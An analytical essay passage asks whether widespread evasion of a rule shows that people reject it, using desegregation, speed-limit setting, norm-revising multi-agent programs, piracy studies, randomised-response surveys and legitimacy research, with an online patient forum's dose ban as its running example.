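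Widespread and sincere evasion is not enough to discredit a rule. Resistance to school desegregation was widespread and organised, it lasted for years, and many of the resisters sincerely believed that the Supreme Court had no right to interfere. But desegregation protected Black children, and white parents could not give up that protection on their behalf. In *Cooper v. Aaron*, a case that arose in Little Rock, the Court held that states could not defeat the children's rights either openly or through "evasive schemes".

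This third-party argument is stronger than the argument from temptation in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the evaders' motives. Even if all 3,000 evaders on the forum rejected the ban on principle, the authority could still justify keeping it if their posts endangered someone else.

An evasion rate can also badly misrepresent the views of the people a rule affects. In the South, white officials and parents decided whether to comply with school desegregation, so a count of evasion would have measured their opinion. Black families had no comparable way to show support by complying, because their children could attend white schools only if officials let them in. Elections would not have corrected the count either, since fewer than one in ten Black adults in Mississippi was registered to vote in the early 1960s.

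The consent of the people a rule protects isn't the only thing that matters. Slaveholders wanted the Fugitive Slave Act, which protected what they regarded as their property. If the support of those who benefit were enough, the Act would have been as well justified as *Brown*. The two differ because Black children were entitled to equal treatment by public schools, and nobody was entitled to own the man in the Ohio farmer's barn. Counting each rule's supporters and opponents would not have settled either point.

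It is less clear whom the forum's ban protects. The most likely person is a newly diagnosed patient who might copy someone else's dose. But nobody has asked her whether she wants the ban, whereas the Black parents who sued for desegregated schools had requested the rule themselves, often at the risk of losing their jobs. The new patient might want to see other people's doses. Almost any authority can name someone its rule supposedly protects, as defenders of segregation did when they claimed to be protecting white children. The third-party argument for the forum's ban would be much stronger if new patients understood the risks and still asked for it.

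### When the rule is wrong

The case for suppression is weakest here, because most of it presumes that the rule is right. In Becker's model, a marshal should stop the Ohio farmer from hiding fugitives the same way he would stop a horse thief, by raising the fine or catching more people. Becker opens his essay with a list of legally restricted activities, ranging from murder and burglary to jaywalking and discrimination against minorities, and he analyses them all in the same way. He does subtract offenders' gains from the harm they do when he calculates society's loss. But someone has to decide what counts as harm, and a court in 1852 that regarded the fugitive as property would have counted his escape as a loss to his owner.

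The free-rider argument has the same difficulty. The farmer who let a fugitive in took no unfair advantage of a neighbour who obeyed the Act and turned fugitives away, because the neighbour's obedience had produced nothing that either of them ought to have wanted. Assurance can also keep a bad practice going. A restaurant owner in the segregated South might have been willing to serve Black customers, but only if the restaurant across the street did too.

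Whether suppression succeeds or fails, the result can't show that the ban is a mistake. If the forum's system catches more evaders and disguised posts become rarer, the forum's operators may conclude that the penalties are working, and if the posts continue, that the penalties are too small. Either conclusion could be correct even if the ban does more harm than good. To find out whether it does, someone would have to learn how many patients are harmed by copying a dose from the forum and how many are harmed because they had nobody to ask.

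## The case for revising rules from evasion data

Some authorities already revise a rule by studying how people break it. American traffic engineers have traditionally set the limit for a particular stretch of road by measuring how fast drivers go and choosing a limit near the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed. Suppose they time 200 cars in free-flowing traffic on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour, and 170 are doing 44 or less. The engineers would probably raise the limit to 45.

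### Letting drivers set the speed limit

The practice assumes that most drivers are sensible. A driver can see the bends and the other traffic, and she doesn't want to crash, so the speed that most drivers choose is some evidence of what the road can safely take. A limit far below that speed makes lawbreakers of people who are driving carefully, and the police can't fine them all. Supporters add that traffic is safer when everyone moves at a similar speed. They often cite David Solomon's 1964 study of rural American highways, in which drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes, while much slower and much faster drivers had more. (Some of the slow cars were probably braking to turn, so the study may exaggerate the danger of driving slowly.)

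Engineers also have better data than the forum's system. A roadside counter records every car that passes, whether or not the police would have stopped it, while the forum's log contains only the 600 evaders whom the filter caught. The practice also doesn't require full compliance. If drivers keep to their old speeds, up to 30 of the 200 will still break the new limit, and the police can concentrate on them.

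Critics reply that limits and speeds push each other up. Route Fifty's *Feds tout pedestrian, cyclist safety measures in new road design rules* (2023) reports safety advocates' argument that the 85th-percentile rule encourages people to drive faster, whether or not it is safe. If drivers habitually go a little over the posted limit, then raising it to 45 will raise their speeds, and engineers will find an 85th-percentile speed of 49 in the next survey and post a limit of 50 without anyone having decided that 50 is safe.

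How far this happens depends on whether drivers choose their speed by the posted limit or by the road itself. In the 1990s Martin Parker studied ordinary roads in 22 states before and after their speed limits changed, some by 15 miles an hour or more. Drivers' speeds typically changed by less than two miles an hour. On roads like these, raising the limit mainly made existing speeds legal. This gives little support to the idea of a rapid spiral, though small increases could still add up over several surveys.

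A more serious objection is that the survey counts only drivers. It leaves out the child waiting to cross the road, who bears much of the risk, and the cyclist who now takes the bus because the traffic frightens him. Black families in the segregated South were similarly absent from any count of compliance with *Brown*.

American guidance has moved towards the critics. According to the National Academies, the National Association of City Transportation Officials called in March 2017 for the repeal of state rules that set limits at the 85th percentile. That July, the federal board that investigates transport accidents recommended changing the national manual on signs and road markings to require engineers to consider factors that had been optional.

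The new edition of the manual, published in December 2023, lists six factors that engineers should weigh: the distribution of speeds, the road's surroundings, its physical characteristics, its geographic setting, its crash record and the trend in past speed studies (reproduced in NACTO's *MUTCD Update #2 Speed Guide for Members*, 2024). Under this edition, engineers should not use the 85th-percentile speed on main roads in cities and suburbs without considering all six. Route Fifty describes the edition as downplaying the old guidance without eliminating it. The federal agency's notice of the edition's first revision (FHWA, 2026) describes that revision's changes as technical corrections.

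The new edition also covers roads where the 85th-percentile speed is well above the limit but the surroundings don't justify a higher one. There, engineers should consider changing the shape of the road, enforcing the limit, or slowing drivers some other way. A survey showing that most drivers speed can therefore lead to narrower lanes instead of a higher limit. Similarly, the forum might have a pharmacist answer questions the same evening. Members would then have less reason to post doses, and the ban could stay as it is.

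### How IRON writes and drops rules

Computer scientists have built programs that automatically revise rules in response to breaches. They mostly test these programs on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs, called agents, act in a shared environment. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) describes one such program, IRON, and its test on a simulated crossroads, a grid of 19 by 19 squares. Three cars enter at every tick of the clock, and each car moves one square per tick. The simulation starts with no rules, so the cars soon collide.

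IRON repeats the same steps throughout a run:

1. It looks for conflicts, which its designers define in advance. At the crossroads, a conflict is a collision.
2. When it finds one, it checks what a car involved could see one tick earlier and creates a rule for that situation. For instance, a car might have to stop whenever another car on its left is heading across its path.
3. It announces the rule to all the cars, and each car obeys or breaks it.
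4. It sorts the cases in which the rule applied according to whether the car obeyed and whether a collision followed, then updates two scores.
5. It deactivates rules that score badly, and merges sets of similar rules that score well into more general ones.

One score measures effectiveness, using only the cars that obeyed. Suppose that in the latest tick, S cars obeyed safely and C cars obeyed but collided anyway. The other score measures necessity, using only the cars that disobeyed. Suppose H of these did so harmlessly and D collided. With the weights that Morales and colleagues chose for their experiment, the results for that tick are:

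> effectiveness = S / (S + 5C)
>
> necessity = 2D / (2D + H)

The weights of 5 and 2 make a collision count for more than a safe passage. If ten cars obey and one of them collides, effectiveness is 9/14, or about 0.64. If ten cars disobey and four of them collide, necessity is 8/14, or about 0.57.

IRON then combines each result with the rule's past record:

> new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest result

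Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest tick gets. If α is 0.1 and the rule's old effectiveness score was 0.80, a result of 0.64 lowers it to about 0.78.

To decide whether to drop a rule, IRON averages each score over a recent period and adds a measure of how much the score has varied. If the total for either score is below 0.2, the rule has failed. Adding the variation makes IRON less likely to drop a rule whose scores fluctuate. When a general rule fails, IRON first restores the specific rules it replaced and keeps any that still work.

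In 100 simulations where cars broke the rules 30 per cent of the time, IRON always settled on a stable set of rules that prevented collisions as long as the cars obeyed them. In one typical run, it created its first rule at tick 13, tried 16 rules in total, and had reduced them to four by tick 3,349. Cars following those four rules took about 27 ticks on average to cross the junction, compared with 46 with traffic lights.

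Morales and colleagues then varied the violation rate from 10 to 90 per cent, with 100 simulations at each rate. IRON settled on a stable set of rules every time at rates up to 50 per cent, less often between 50 and 80 per cent, and never above 80 per cent.

### What IRON needs rule-breakers for

IRON also requires some cars to disobey. If every car obeyed a rule, D and H would both be zero, and the necessity formula could not be calculated. IRON could detect that obedient cars were safe, but not whether they would have been just as safe without the rule. This is a precise version of Custers's worry about perfect enforcement. IRON is also quite different from desuetude, because a rule can fail within a few thousand ticks while it is still being enforced.

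IRON also doesn't require knowing why anyone broke the rule. A driver who ran a stop sign on principle and one who was late for work provide the same evidence if neither hit anything. For the forum, this avoids the problem of identically worded posts. If a thousand members had posted their own doses and nobody had come to harm, that would be a reason to reconsider the ban, whatever the members thought of it.

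IRON's tolerance of 50 per cent violations was measured with simulated cars that break rules at random. Each car has the same preset probability of disobeying, which doesn't depend on whether ignoring an order to stop would save time or on any judgement of the rule. The experiment shows that IRON can cope with a lot of random disobedience, but it is little evidence of how IRON would cope with dissent.

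Random disobedience also gives better evidence than real disobedience, because people tend to break rules when they think they can do so safely. Drivers run a stop sign at three in the morning, when they can see that the road is empty, and a program that scored those breaches might rate the sign as unnecessary at noon. In the forum, the members who post doses are mostly experienced patients writing for one another. Their posts could do very little harm even if the ban protects newly diagnosed patients.

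One of the four surviving rules shows how much depends on the threshold. It required a car to stop when another car was immediately in front, heading the same way. Breaking it usually did no harm, so its necessity score averaged only 0.33, compared with 0.90 for the rule about cars on the left. Morales and colleagues call it a preventive rule, to be followed "just in case". It survived because they had set the threshold at 0.2. A higher threshold might have removed it, and cars would occasionally have collided. The dose ban may well be a preventive rule too. If one disguised post in 5,000 puts somebody in hospital, nearly every breach is harmless, but someone still has to decide whether that one is acceptable.

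IRON's scores also leave out some of the downsides of obeying. A car that stops for no good reason loses time, but it counts as a safe passage. Similarly, if a patient obeyed the ban and took the wrong dose because she couldn't ask anyone, her error would not count against the ban unless the designers had thought to include such errors.

### Counting a rule's mistakes in both directions

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Data-Driven Norm Revision, which starts from an existing rule and records of how agents behaved under it. Each record, or trace, covers one agent's behaviour from start to finish, such as a car's journey along a motorway. A separate evaluator, either a person or a program, labels each trace according to whether the behaviour served the system's objective. The revision program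 then compares these labels with what the rule permits.

Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate this with four traces, each a different combination of label and rule:

| Trace | Effect on the objective | Under the old rule | The old rule's mistake | Under a better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serves it | Complies | None | Complies |
| 2 | Harms it | Complies | Too lax | Breaks it |
| 3 | Serves it | Breaks it | Too strict | Complies |
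| 4 | Harms it | Breaks it | None | Breaks it |

Authorities usually count traces 3 and 4 together as violations. Here, trace 3 is counted as an error in the rule, because the rule forbids something useful. Trace 2 is also an error in the rule, because an agent does harm without breaking any rule. The old rule classifies two of the four traces correctly, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, while the better rule's accuracy is 100 per cent.

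Each rule in the method has a condition that starts it, a prohibited state, and a deadline that ends it. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of the motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The program can weaken this rule by raising the speed limit, ending the restriction sooner or applying it to fewer vehicles, and it can strengthen the rule by doing the opposite. It can also make one part of the rule stricter and another more lenient. It generates many candidate rules from the recorded journeys and chooses the most accurate.

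Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the method in a traffic simulator, on a ten-kilometre stretch of motorway. They ran 100 simulations, each with a randomly chosen speed rule and 1,500 cars and trucks. A journey was labelled as serving the objective if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. The revision program received only the labels, not the criteria behind them.

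The original rules classified 54 per cent of journeys correctly on average. Weakening them raised this only to 56 per cent, while strengthening them raised it to 75 per cent and allowing any change raised it to 78 per cent. Weakening helped so little because few of the original rules were too strict. On average, 44 per cent of journeys complied with the rule but failed the objective, and only 3 per cent broke the rule but met the objective. In this experiment, obedient drivers provided most of the evidence that the rules were bad, and a study of violations alone would have missed it.

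The simulation also separates people's willingness to break a rule from how often they break it. A quarter of the vehicles ignored the speed rule and went as fast as they could, but only about 7 per cent of journeys broke it, because some limits were higher than the speed the vehicles would have gone anyway and slow traffic sometimes held them back. An official who saw only the 7 per cent figure might easily have concluded that nearly everyone respected the limits.

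The improvement was much smaller on fresh data. When the researchers ran the motorway again with no rule in force, the revised rules classified 59 per cent of the new journeys correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the original rules. The revised rules had partly fitted the way vehicles behaved under the original ones. Speed surveys have a similar weakness, since drivers' speeds may depend partly on the current limit.

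### Why no program can promise the best rule

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), proves that finding a rule of this kind that classifies every trace correctly is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed rule against the traces, but no known method finds such a rule quickly for every large problem, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Sometimes no single rule of this form can separate all the good traces from the bad.

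Finding the smallest change to an existing rule that makes it classify everything correctly is also NP-complete. Dell'Anna and colleagues say a small change can be desirable because the people using a system may already accept the existing rule. This reasoning takes some account of acceptance, but it depends on the assumption that people accept the old rule and would still accept a slightly different one.

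The 2022 method therefore searches for a good rule that can be found reasonably quickly, which may not be the best one. In the experiment, the program considered at most eight new speed limits at a time. If the existing rule banned anything above 10 km/h, the highest candidate might be 24, even if the best limit was between 30 and 40.

Dell'Anna and colleagues themselves describe a worse failure, caused by poor data. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it jams the road. Every recorded journey then obeys the limit but takes too long. From this record, the program can only propose stricter rules, when the limit should be raised. The researchers suggest collecting data under different rules, or under no rule at all. The forum could do this with the three-month trial of a board for members' own doses.

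### Changing the penalty instead

Sometimes the rule is sound and people break it because the penalty is too small. In earlier work from 2020, Dell'Anna and two colleagues keep the rule and revise the sanction. In the motorway experiment, for instance, the quarter of vehicles that ignored the limits could represent drivers rich enough to pay the fine, and a larger fine might change their behaviour.

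The 2020 method assumes that the agents' preferences are known. In the forum example, members valued getting an answer that night at three days of access, so an expected penalty of two days didn't deter them, but one of four days did. Without that figure, a system would have to guess, and guessing too high would lead to harsh penalties for members who break the rule by accident.

Even a complete record of members' preferences would not necessarily show what they thought of the ban. One member might be willing to lose eight days because she is in pain and wants an answer, and another because she believes the ban is unjust. A large enough penalty would stop both, and the fall in evasion would look the same in either case.

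### A useless rule and a rule without consent

All these programs take the objective as given. IRON's designers define what counts as a conflict, and Data-Driven Norm Revision treats the evaluator's labels as the truth. The programs can therefore show that a rule fails to serve the objective or that people could do without the rule, but they can't show that the people under it reject the objective or deny the authority's right to pursue it.

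If a marshal in 1852 had applied IRON's scores to the Fugitive Slave Act and defined a conflict as an escape, the Act could have looked both effective and necessary. Suppose slave-catchers usually found the fugitives whom farmers turned away, as the Act required, while those whom farmers hid usually reached Canada. Obeying the Act would then have seemed to prevent conflicts, and breaking it would have counted as harmful. Each successful rescue would have raised the Act's necessity score, so thousands of farmers breaking the law in disgust would have made it look more necessary.

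The same blindness can help a good rule. If the objective had been for Black and white children to attend the same schools, the program would have counted each scheme southern officials used to keep a school segregated as evidence that desegregation law was necessary. It would have kept the law despite white parents' resistance, which is the right result, but only because somebody had chosen the right objective.

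People can also consent to a rule that isn't useful. Suppose every member of the forum votes for a rule that posts must open with a line advising readers to consult a doctor. Most members forget the line, nobody reads it, and leaving it out never hurts anyone. IRON would soon drop the rule. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the members would be glad to lose it or would still want to keep it because they think it makes the forum look responsible.

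The choice of objective can also make it impossible for evidence to count against a rule. If the forum's system defines a conflict as a post that states a dose, every breach of the ban counts as harmful, so H is zero and the necessity score will rise towards its maximum even if no patient has ever copied a dose. If it defines a conflict as a patient who was harmed, the score can fall, but the system then needs information it probably doesn't have. A collision happens in plain view one tick after the mistake, while a patient who copies a dose may fall ill at home three weeks later and never mention it.

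### Building rules from users' complaints

A program can reflect people's opinions more closely if the people it regulates decide what counts as a conflict. Mendizabal Borda (2015), in *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*, tried this with DESMON, a descendant of IRON for online communities, where a conflict arises when users complain about something another user has uploaded.

Mendizabal Borda had worked with Fanscup, a network of sites for football fans, which had appointed its most active users as moderators. Some never moderated anything, and others ignored the published rules and enforced their own. Most users never read the rules. He hoped that people would follow rules more willingly if they had helped to make them, an idea he took from the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

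IRON activates a rule after a single collision, which makes sense for cars but would let one football fan's complaint create a rule for everyone. DESMON gives a new rule no force at first. It waits until it has enough observations, then calculates the average share of breaches that led to complaints. It activates the rule if the share is above an upper threshold and discards it if the share is below a lower one. It can later drop an active rule that no longer scores well or revive a discarded one. The calculation is similar to IRON's necessity score, but it counts complaints as the harm, so it measures what users object to.

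Mendizabal Borda tested this on simulated communities of moderates, who complain about material such as spam and insults, and spammers, who upload it. He reports that DESMON produced rules that reflected the majority's opinion. Where spammers were in the majority, he hoped it would produce no rules. That outcome would match what most users wanted but would not help the moderates.

A majority's complaints are also a poor substitute for consent when the majority wants to silence someone. Many white diners in the segregated South would have complained about a Black customer at the next table. A program that turned their complaints into a rule would have reflected the opinion of most people in the room.

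Complaints in the forum wouldn't fully measure support for the ban. A member can complain about a post that states a dose, but in a system like DESMON she can't complain that the system deleted one. People who want the ban would therefore supply evidence for it, while its opponents could only stay quiet. The forum could fix this by also letting members object to deletions, and by checking that the filter didn't delete their objections for mentioning a dose.

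Disguised posts would distort the count in the opposite direction. The members most likely to complain about a dose are those who worry about newcomers, and many of them can't read the shorthand, so they would pass over thousands of coded posts without objecting. Even if nobody was trying to manipulate the scores, DESMON would record those posts as harmless breaches, and might drop the ban because its supporters didn't know anyone was breaking it.

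## How to tell rejection of a rule from temptation to break it

Even a complete count of disguised posts would not tell the forum's operators how many members reject the ban, because evaders come from two groups. Let r be the share of all members who reject the ban, p the share of those rejecters who evade it, and q the share of the remaining members who evade it although they accept it. The overall share of evaders, e, is then:

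> e = r·p + (1 − r)·q

At best, the operators can estimate e. Suppose e is 30 per cent, or 2,700 of the forum's 9,000 members (rounded down from one in three to simplify the arithmetic), and p, the share of rejecters who evade the ban, is 60 per cent. The other rejecters may fear suspension or have no dose to post. Rearranging the equation gives r = (e − q) / (p − q), so r depends on q, the share of members who accept the ban but give in to temptation.

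| q | r | Members who reject the ban | Evasion if q falls to 0 and p stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 3,600 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4,500 | 30% |

The forum could therefore have the same 2,700 evaders whether all its members support the ban or half oppose it. In practice the operators wouldn't know p either. If q is zero and p is only 0.30, every member rejects the ban, but most still obey it.

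The equation also assumes that each member either rejects the ban or accepts it. A member might accept only part of it, wanting to forbid advice about other people's doses but let people report their own, so the operators would first have to decide what counts as rejection.

### Offering a lawful substitute

The last column of the table suggests a test. Suppose the forum adopts the earlier idea of a pharmacist who answers questions for free the same evening, and that q then falls to zero while rejecters evade as often as before. If evasion falls from 30 to 24 per cent, r was 0.40, and if it stops, r was 0.

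The test is useful even without a figure for p. Once q is zero, everyone who still evades rejects the ban, so if 24 per cent of members still evade, at least 24 per cent reject it. That figure doesn't include members who reject the ban but obey it.

Either assumption could be false. Members who accept the ban may keep asking their friends out of habit, or because the pharmacist is slow. If nobody rejected the ban and q fell only from 0.30 to 0.24, the operators would see the same 24 per cent and wrongly conclude that nearly a quarter of the members rejected it. Rejecters may also use the pharmacist, since someone can think the ban is wrong and still prefer a professional's answer. If r was 0.40 and the pharmacist reduced p from 0.60 to 0.15, evasion would fall to 6 per cent, and the ban would look popular while 3,600 members opposed it.

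A dispute between the American network NBC and Apple shows how lawful substitutes affect evasion. Apple charged one price for nearly every television episode in its iTunes store, but NBC wanted to vary its prices. They failed to agree, and on 1 December 2007 Apple finished removing NBC's programmes. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the removal as a natural experiment. They tracked daily downloads of older episodes through a popular index of files for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that many pirates used. They compared downloads in the two weeks before the removal with downloads in the two weeks after, both for NBC and for ABC, CBS and Fox, which had stayed on iTunes. Anything that affected all television piracy that December should have affected the other networks too.

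Piracy of NBC's episodes rose by 11.4 per cent relative to the other networks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.4 to 19.4 per cent. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2008. Thousands of viewers are unlikely to have decided on 1 December that copyright was unjust, so r probably hardly changed, and q probably rose because the lawful option had gone.

The increase came to about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues suggest that piracy has a fixed cost, such as learning to use BitTorrent or getting over one's scruples the first time. Someone who has paid that cost can download as much as she likes for nothing, and may take more than she used to buy. (The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could have been smaller than the lost sales.)

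If they are right, restoring the substitute may not bring q back down. After NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by a statistically insignificant 7.7 per cent relative to the other networks. But a new television season was starting, which made downloads erratic, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth. The study is therefore much better evidence that people evade when a lawful option disappears than that they keep evading when it returns. Still, the forum's operators would do better to offer a pharmacist before members learn the shorthand.

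Adding a lawful option can reduce evasion. Slides from MESA's *HITS Keynote Streaming Sharing Stealing* (2016), a talk to the entertainment industry, give two later results from research by some of the same people. Putting ABC's programmes on the streaming site Hulu in 2009 reduced piracy of them by 18 per cent, and releasing older films on iTunes reduced their piracy by 6.5 per cent. Not everyone who went on pirating ABC's programmes was necessarily an opponent of copyright. Hulu was free at the time but available only in the United States, so many pirates had gained no new lawful option. Price matters too. While NBC's episodes were still on sale, people were downloading pirated copies about 400,000 times a day, and many of them may have preferred not to pay.

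### Other tests, and what defeats them

If someone keeps breaking a rule when she no longer gains anything by it, temptation is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a member's doctor takes her off her tablets, and she continues to post her old dose for other patients. She may well think the ban on posting doses is wrong. But she may also enjoy being thanked, or accept the ban and find it hard to refuse a friend in pain. Some people continue out of habit, like the schoolchildren who say "unalive" in class. If she stops posting, that is even less informative, because evading the ban takes effort and risks a suspension, so someone who rejects the rule will usually stop too when she has nothing to gain.

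The operators could instead ask whether evaders would keep the ban for everyone else. A secret ballot would do this fairly directly, because members would state their opinion of the rule and the operators wouldn't have to infer it from conduct. An evader who votes to keep the ban has probably given in to temptation, but there are exceptions. An American bootlegger in the 1920s had a good reason to vote for Prohibition, since legal competition would have ruined him. An experienced patient might sincerely think that the ban is right for newcomers but wrong for her, and vote to keep it even though her own evasion was principled. The operators could distinguish votes like hers by adding a third option, to keep the ban but exempt anyone who has been a member for more than a year.

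Another test is whether evaders object when they have a safe channel, one that carries no penalty for objecting. If most of them do, the operators have good evidence of rejection. If they stay silent, temptation becomes a more likely explanation, but only if they trust the channel and expect somebody to read their objections. A member who has seen fifty objections ignored may not bother to send another.

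People also object for gain. Research in Dallas, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the prospect of savings made property owners who were not wealthy more likely to formally challenge their tax bills. Similarly, a forum member who appeals against her suspension may just want to be back by tonight. An objection to the ban from a member who never posts doses would be better evidence that members reject it.

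Finally, the operators could look at who evades. If most evaders are patients with no appointment for months, the cause could be temptation, because they gain most from a quick answer, or rejection, because they have the best reason to think the ban unfair. To separate the two, a researcher needs people's opinions of the ban to change while their gain from evading stays about the same.

American elections come close to providing this. Cullen, Turner and Washington (2018), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes Toward Government and Tax Evasion*, first used survey data to show that people who share the president's party tend to trust the administration more and to think better of its tax and spending policies. They then found that in counties that strongly favoured one party, taxpayers evaded less federal income tax after that party took the presidency. A change of president has little effect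 on how easy it is to hide cash income, so some of the earlier evasion was probably due to people's attitudes to the government. But a new president may also change the tax code or the auditors' priorities. These taxpayers may also have objected to the president rather than the tax. The definition of rejection used here covers objections to a rule's maker as well as to the rule, but the two call for different remedies.

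### Surveys that protect people who admit a breach

It would be easier to ask evaders why they do it, but few members would admit to disguising doses in a survey run by the system that suspends people for it. Researchers sometimes get round this by asking why other people break a rule. A World Bank blog post, *Paying taxes because you want*, reports answers to this question about tax in South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The most common were that taxes were too high or that people couldn't afford them. In each country, between 8 and 11 per cent of respondents said that the tax system was unfair, and between 8 and 11 per cent said that the government wasted or stole the money.

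Respondents may have been guessing about their neighbours or describing themselves without saying so. The most common answer, that taxes are too high, is the least helpful, because it could mean that the respondent thinks the rate is unjust or that she would rather keep the money.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people who answer questions about themselves. In a simple version, each member tosses a coin and keeps the result secret. If it lands heads, she answers yes regardless; if tails, she truthfully answers whether she has posted a disguised dose. Nobody who sees a yes can be sure she has broken the ban, because she may have tossed heads.

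The operators can still estimate how many members evade the rule. Suppose 1,000 members take part and 650 say yes. About 500 of them tossed heads and said yes automatically, so the other 150 came from the 500 or so who tossed tails and answered truthfully. That is about 30 per cent of the tails group, and because the coin toss makes this group a random sample, 30 per cent is also an estimate for all members. In general, if y is the share who say yes, the estimated share of evaders is 2y − 1.

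This could provide the missing numbers in the equation. The operators could divide members at random into three groups and ask each group a different question, using the coin every time:

1. Have you posted a disguised dose?
2. Do you think the ban is wrong?
3. Are both of these true of you?

Suppose the estimates are 30, 40 and 24 per cent. The third figure is r·p, so p is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.60. Subtracting 24 from 30 leaves 6 per cent of members who evade the ban although they accept it. Since 60 per cent of members accept the ban, q is 0.06 / 0.60, or 0.10. These values of p and q put the forum in the second row of the table.

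But the estimates would be rough, since about half of the answers contain no information. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on an estimate of 30 per cent is about six points, compared with about three if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Errors in all three estimates affect p and q.

The protection is also incomplete. If 30 per cent of members evade the ban, 46 per cent of those who say yes are evaders, so saying yes still makes a member more suspect, while saying no clears her completely. A law-abiding member who tosses heads may therefore refuse to say yes to something she hasn't done. If 100 of the 500 members who toss heads refuse, only 550 people say yes, and the estimate drops from 30 to 10 per cent. A version in which the coin sometimes requires a no would weaken the incentive to refuse.

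Forum members would also need to toss a real coin at home, because if the system generated the random numbers, it could identify who had answered truthfully. The system could also compare a member's answers with everything she had posted. The list method that Chen and Yang used in Beijing also works only if people believe it protects them.

### Perceived legitimacy in Chicago

The psychologist Tom Tyler conducted the best-known study of whether people obey the law because they accept it or because they fear punishment. In 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they reinterviewed 804 of them. The residents said how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and what they thought of the police and courts. Tyler reports in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) that the strongest influence on compliance was whether people thought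 breaking the law was morally wrong. Perceived legitimacy came second, and people's estimates of their risk of being caught and punished came last.

Tyler thinks that perceived legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. People want a chance to give their side, neutral decisions, respectful treatment, and evidence that the authority has considered their needs. He interviewed people at a Chicago traffic court where judges often dismissed minor cases because the defendant had taken the trouble to attend. Defendants left without a fine or a record, and many were angry because they had wanted a hearing. An automated enforcer that reversed a suspension without explanation might get the same reaction.

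If Tyler is right, q is probably low for many everyday laws, since most people who accept a law also obey it. Evasion would then be better evidence of rejection than the deterrence model implies. But the people he interviewed were thinking about human police, who miss most speeding and littering. Their estimates of risk might affect their compliance much more under a system that caught four breaches in five.

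The evidence that perceived legitimacy causes compliance at all is weaker than the ranking suggests. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of the book in which Tyler published the study, praised the data but pointed out that several causal models could fit them equally well. Tyler interviewed the same people twice, which was the study's great strength because it let him see whether their opinions and behaviour changed together. But only 291 people in the second round had had a substantial encounter with the police or courts, and Hamilton thought the results based on repeated interviews most needed replication.

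Three decades of research later, Nagin and Telep still found little evidence that the association was causal (*Procedural justice and legal compliance*, 2020). They argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and history, so one polite officer is unlikely to change them. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake. When they first made this criticism in 2017, Tyler replied that experiments in other fields justified going ahead with reforms, according to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017). *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments, concludes that fair treatment does have a causal role.

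Causation could also run the other way, a possibility that Trinkner and colleagues (2019) investigate in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*. A forum member who has no objection to the ban might disguise a dose because she wants a quick answer, then decide after two suspensions that the system is unfair. A survey would then find that she rejects the ban and evades it, and the operators would probably conclude that she evades it because she rejects it. To avoid this mistake, they would have to ask members for their opinions before suspending anyone.

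Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, changed people's opinions experimentally. In one of their five experiments, 608 Americans read about a man whom police had fined $1,000 for a disruptive protest in a park. Some read that he was protesting against government corruption, and others that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. The researchers also varied whether the police had a reputation for fairness or for corruption and bias.

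People who read about the corruption protest rated the police less legitimate (3.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34) and were less willing to obey them (4.80, compared with 5.34). A reputation for fairness raised perceived legitimacy from 3.48 to 4.10 but had no detectable effect on willingness to obey. This may be only weak evidence against Tyler's emphasis on procedure. The participants received 25 cents each to read a short story and say what they would do, which is very different from being stopped by an officer. Being told that a police force is fair may also have less effect than being treated fairly by it.

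Evasion rates are also hard to interpret because people may break one rule partly out of anger about how another is enforced. In another of their experiments, 414 participants read the story about John and then read that the same police would start fining people $100 for being in the park between 8 pm and 8 am. Those who had read about the corruption protest were slightly less willing to obey the new rule (5.48 compared with 5.93), although the rule was the same for everyone. Similarly, if the forum suspended patients for harmless reports of their own doses, other members might become more willing to break its rule against selling tablets, even if nobody thought that rule was wrong.

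### Why people pay their taxes

Economists study a similar question, which they call tax morale: people's reasons for paying tax other than the financial ones in the deterrence model. These include a sense of duty, approval of how the government spends the money, and a belief that other people are paying. Luttmer and Singhal reviewed the evidence in *Tax Morale* (2014) and concluded that tax morale is an important part of compliance. They found less evidence of a reliable way to use it to raise revenue.

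In *Tax morale, public goods, and politics*, Sandholtz and Vicente (2026) worked with a city government in Mozambique to test different messages to property owners. They found that telling owners how municipal taxes paid for local public goods raised their tax morale, especially where such goods were scarce, but didn't affect how they voted. A separate message about the role of taxes in the city's political autonomy did increase electoral support. People can therefore become more willing to pay a tax without becoming more supportive of the government that collects it. Similarly, if the forum published figures on patients whom the ban had protected, and evasion fell, the operators couldn't conclude that members had come to accept the system's right to make the rules.

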